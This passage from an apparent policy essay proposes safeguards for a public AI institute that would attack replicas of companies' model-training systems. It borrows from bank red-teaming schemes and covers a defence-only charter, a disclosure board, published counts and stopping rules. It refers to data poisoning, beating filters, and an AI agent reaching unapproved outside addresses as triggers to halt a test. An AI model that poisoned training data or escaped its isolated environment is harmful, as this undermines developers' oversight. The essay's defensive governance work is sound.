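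The banking schemes suggest that even attacks on replicas don't require a large team of state attackers. Under the EU's rules, each test has a manager and at least one deputy, who should be able to challenge the attackers' plans. A DNB official told the Dutch Association of Insurers that the Dutch team can manage with only nine people because it works closely with experts at the firms. CAISSI could probably afford a team of that size, but its managers would need experience of planting flaws in models to know when a contractor's attack was too easy.

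The designs also work better together. An institute that begins with its own small models would learn which attacks are worth a company's time, and would have something to offer when it asks for access to a replica. If no company agrees, the institute would still have useful results.

### Safeguards

The bank schemes already use several safeguards that an AI institute could copy. Other safeguards adapt ideas from earlier sections, and nobody has tried them on attacks against training.

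A defence-only charter would limit what the institute may do with its skills. It could forbid staff from attacking a model's training without the owner's consent, making poisoned data for use against a real target, or giving an intelligence agency details of a weakness before developers have had a chance to fix it. It could also require staff to name the filter, detector or training method that each experiment is meant to test. The charter couldn't make the knowledge harmless, since a researcher who has learned to beat a filter can take that skill to another employer. A minister could also quietly rewrite the charter unless it were part of the law.

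Someone also has to decide what to publish and when. A disclosure board could do this, with members including the institute's researchers, academics, and a representative of small developers and the makers of open-weight models. Large developers and intelligence agencies would have useful information, but both can gain from delay, so the board might consult them without giving them a vote. It would disclose by default and set a date for publication or review at the first meeting. Members would need to see the weaknesses in detail and could leak them, so a board of five or six would be safer than one with a seat for every interested group.

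Separating the staff who run tests from those who regulate would help with trust. DNB's test team is separate from the department that supervises financial firms and doesn't give it the results. Firms report to their supervisors themselves after the test. The European Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the firm being tested. An AI institute could similarly separate the people who attack a company's replica from those who advise ministers on regulation or buy models for the government.

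But if nobody is allowed to see more than one company's results, a public institute loses its main advantage, which is being able to compare companies. The institute could let a few senior people see every company's results, but not the filter code or poisoned text behind them. Each company's material would stay in its own store, and testers would delete it at the end, as the EU's rules already require for stolen passwords and keys.

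Publishing counts of attacks and repairs would let outsiders judge whether the programme was doing anything. The CBEST review shows that regulators can publish numbers without revealing methods. An AI institute could improve on it by reporting how many attacks it tried, how many worked, how many weaknesses the companies had repaired, and how many had gone unrepaired for more than, say, six months. In a pilot with one or two companies, readers could easily guess whose weaknesses the numbers described. On Banerjee and Aarne's timetable, three to five companies would be taking part by the second year, so the institute might wait until then and publish both years' counts together. It could still announce the pilot at the outset.

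A stopping rule is the safeguard most directly relevant to AISI's incident in July 2026, which went on for about three days before anyone noticed. In the bank schemes, the control group can halt a test at any time if it fears damage. The EU's rules also require kill switches tied to scope and date, so the attackers' tools should stop working outside the agreed systems or after the agreed day. In an attack on a replica, the two sides could agree beforehand that certain events end the exercise automatically:

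- A poisoned file leaves the isolated machines.
- An AI agent reaches an outside address that nobody approved.
- The attackers find a way from the replica into the company's real training systems.

People running an exercise may want to finish it, so someone outside the attacking team should be able to stop it without the team's agreement. The company should have the same power, although it could misuse it to end an embarrassing exercise early. Requiring the institute to publish how many exercises were halted, and which side halted each one, would discourage this.

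The institute would also need a rule for stopping a line of research. If its staff found a method that worked on every model they tried and no defence could stop, they could pause work on strengthening the attack and spend a fixed period, perhaps six months, only on defences. The disclosure board would then decide whether the attack work should resume. The pause would slow the research, and a rival might find the same method in the meantime, but it would prevent the institute from perfecting an attack that nobody yet knew how to stop.
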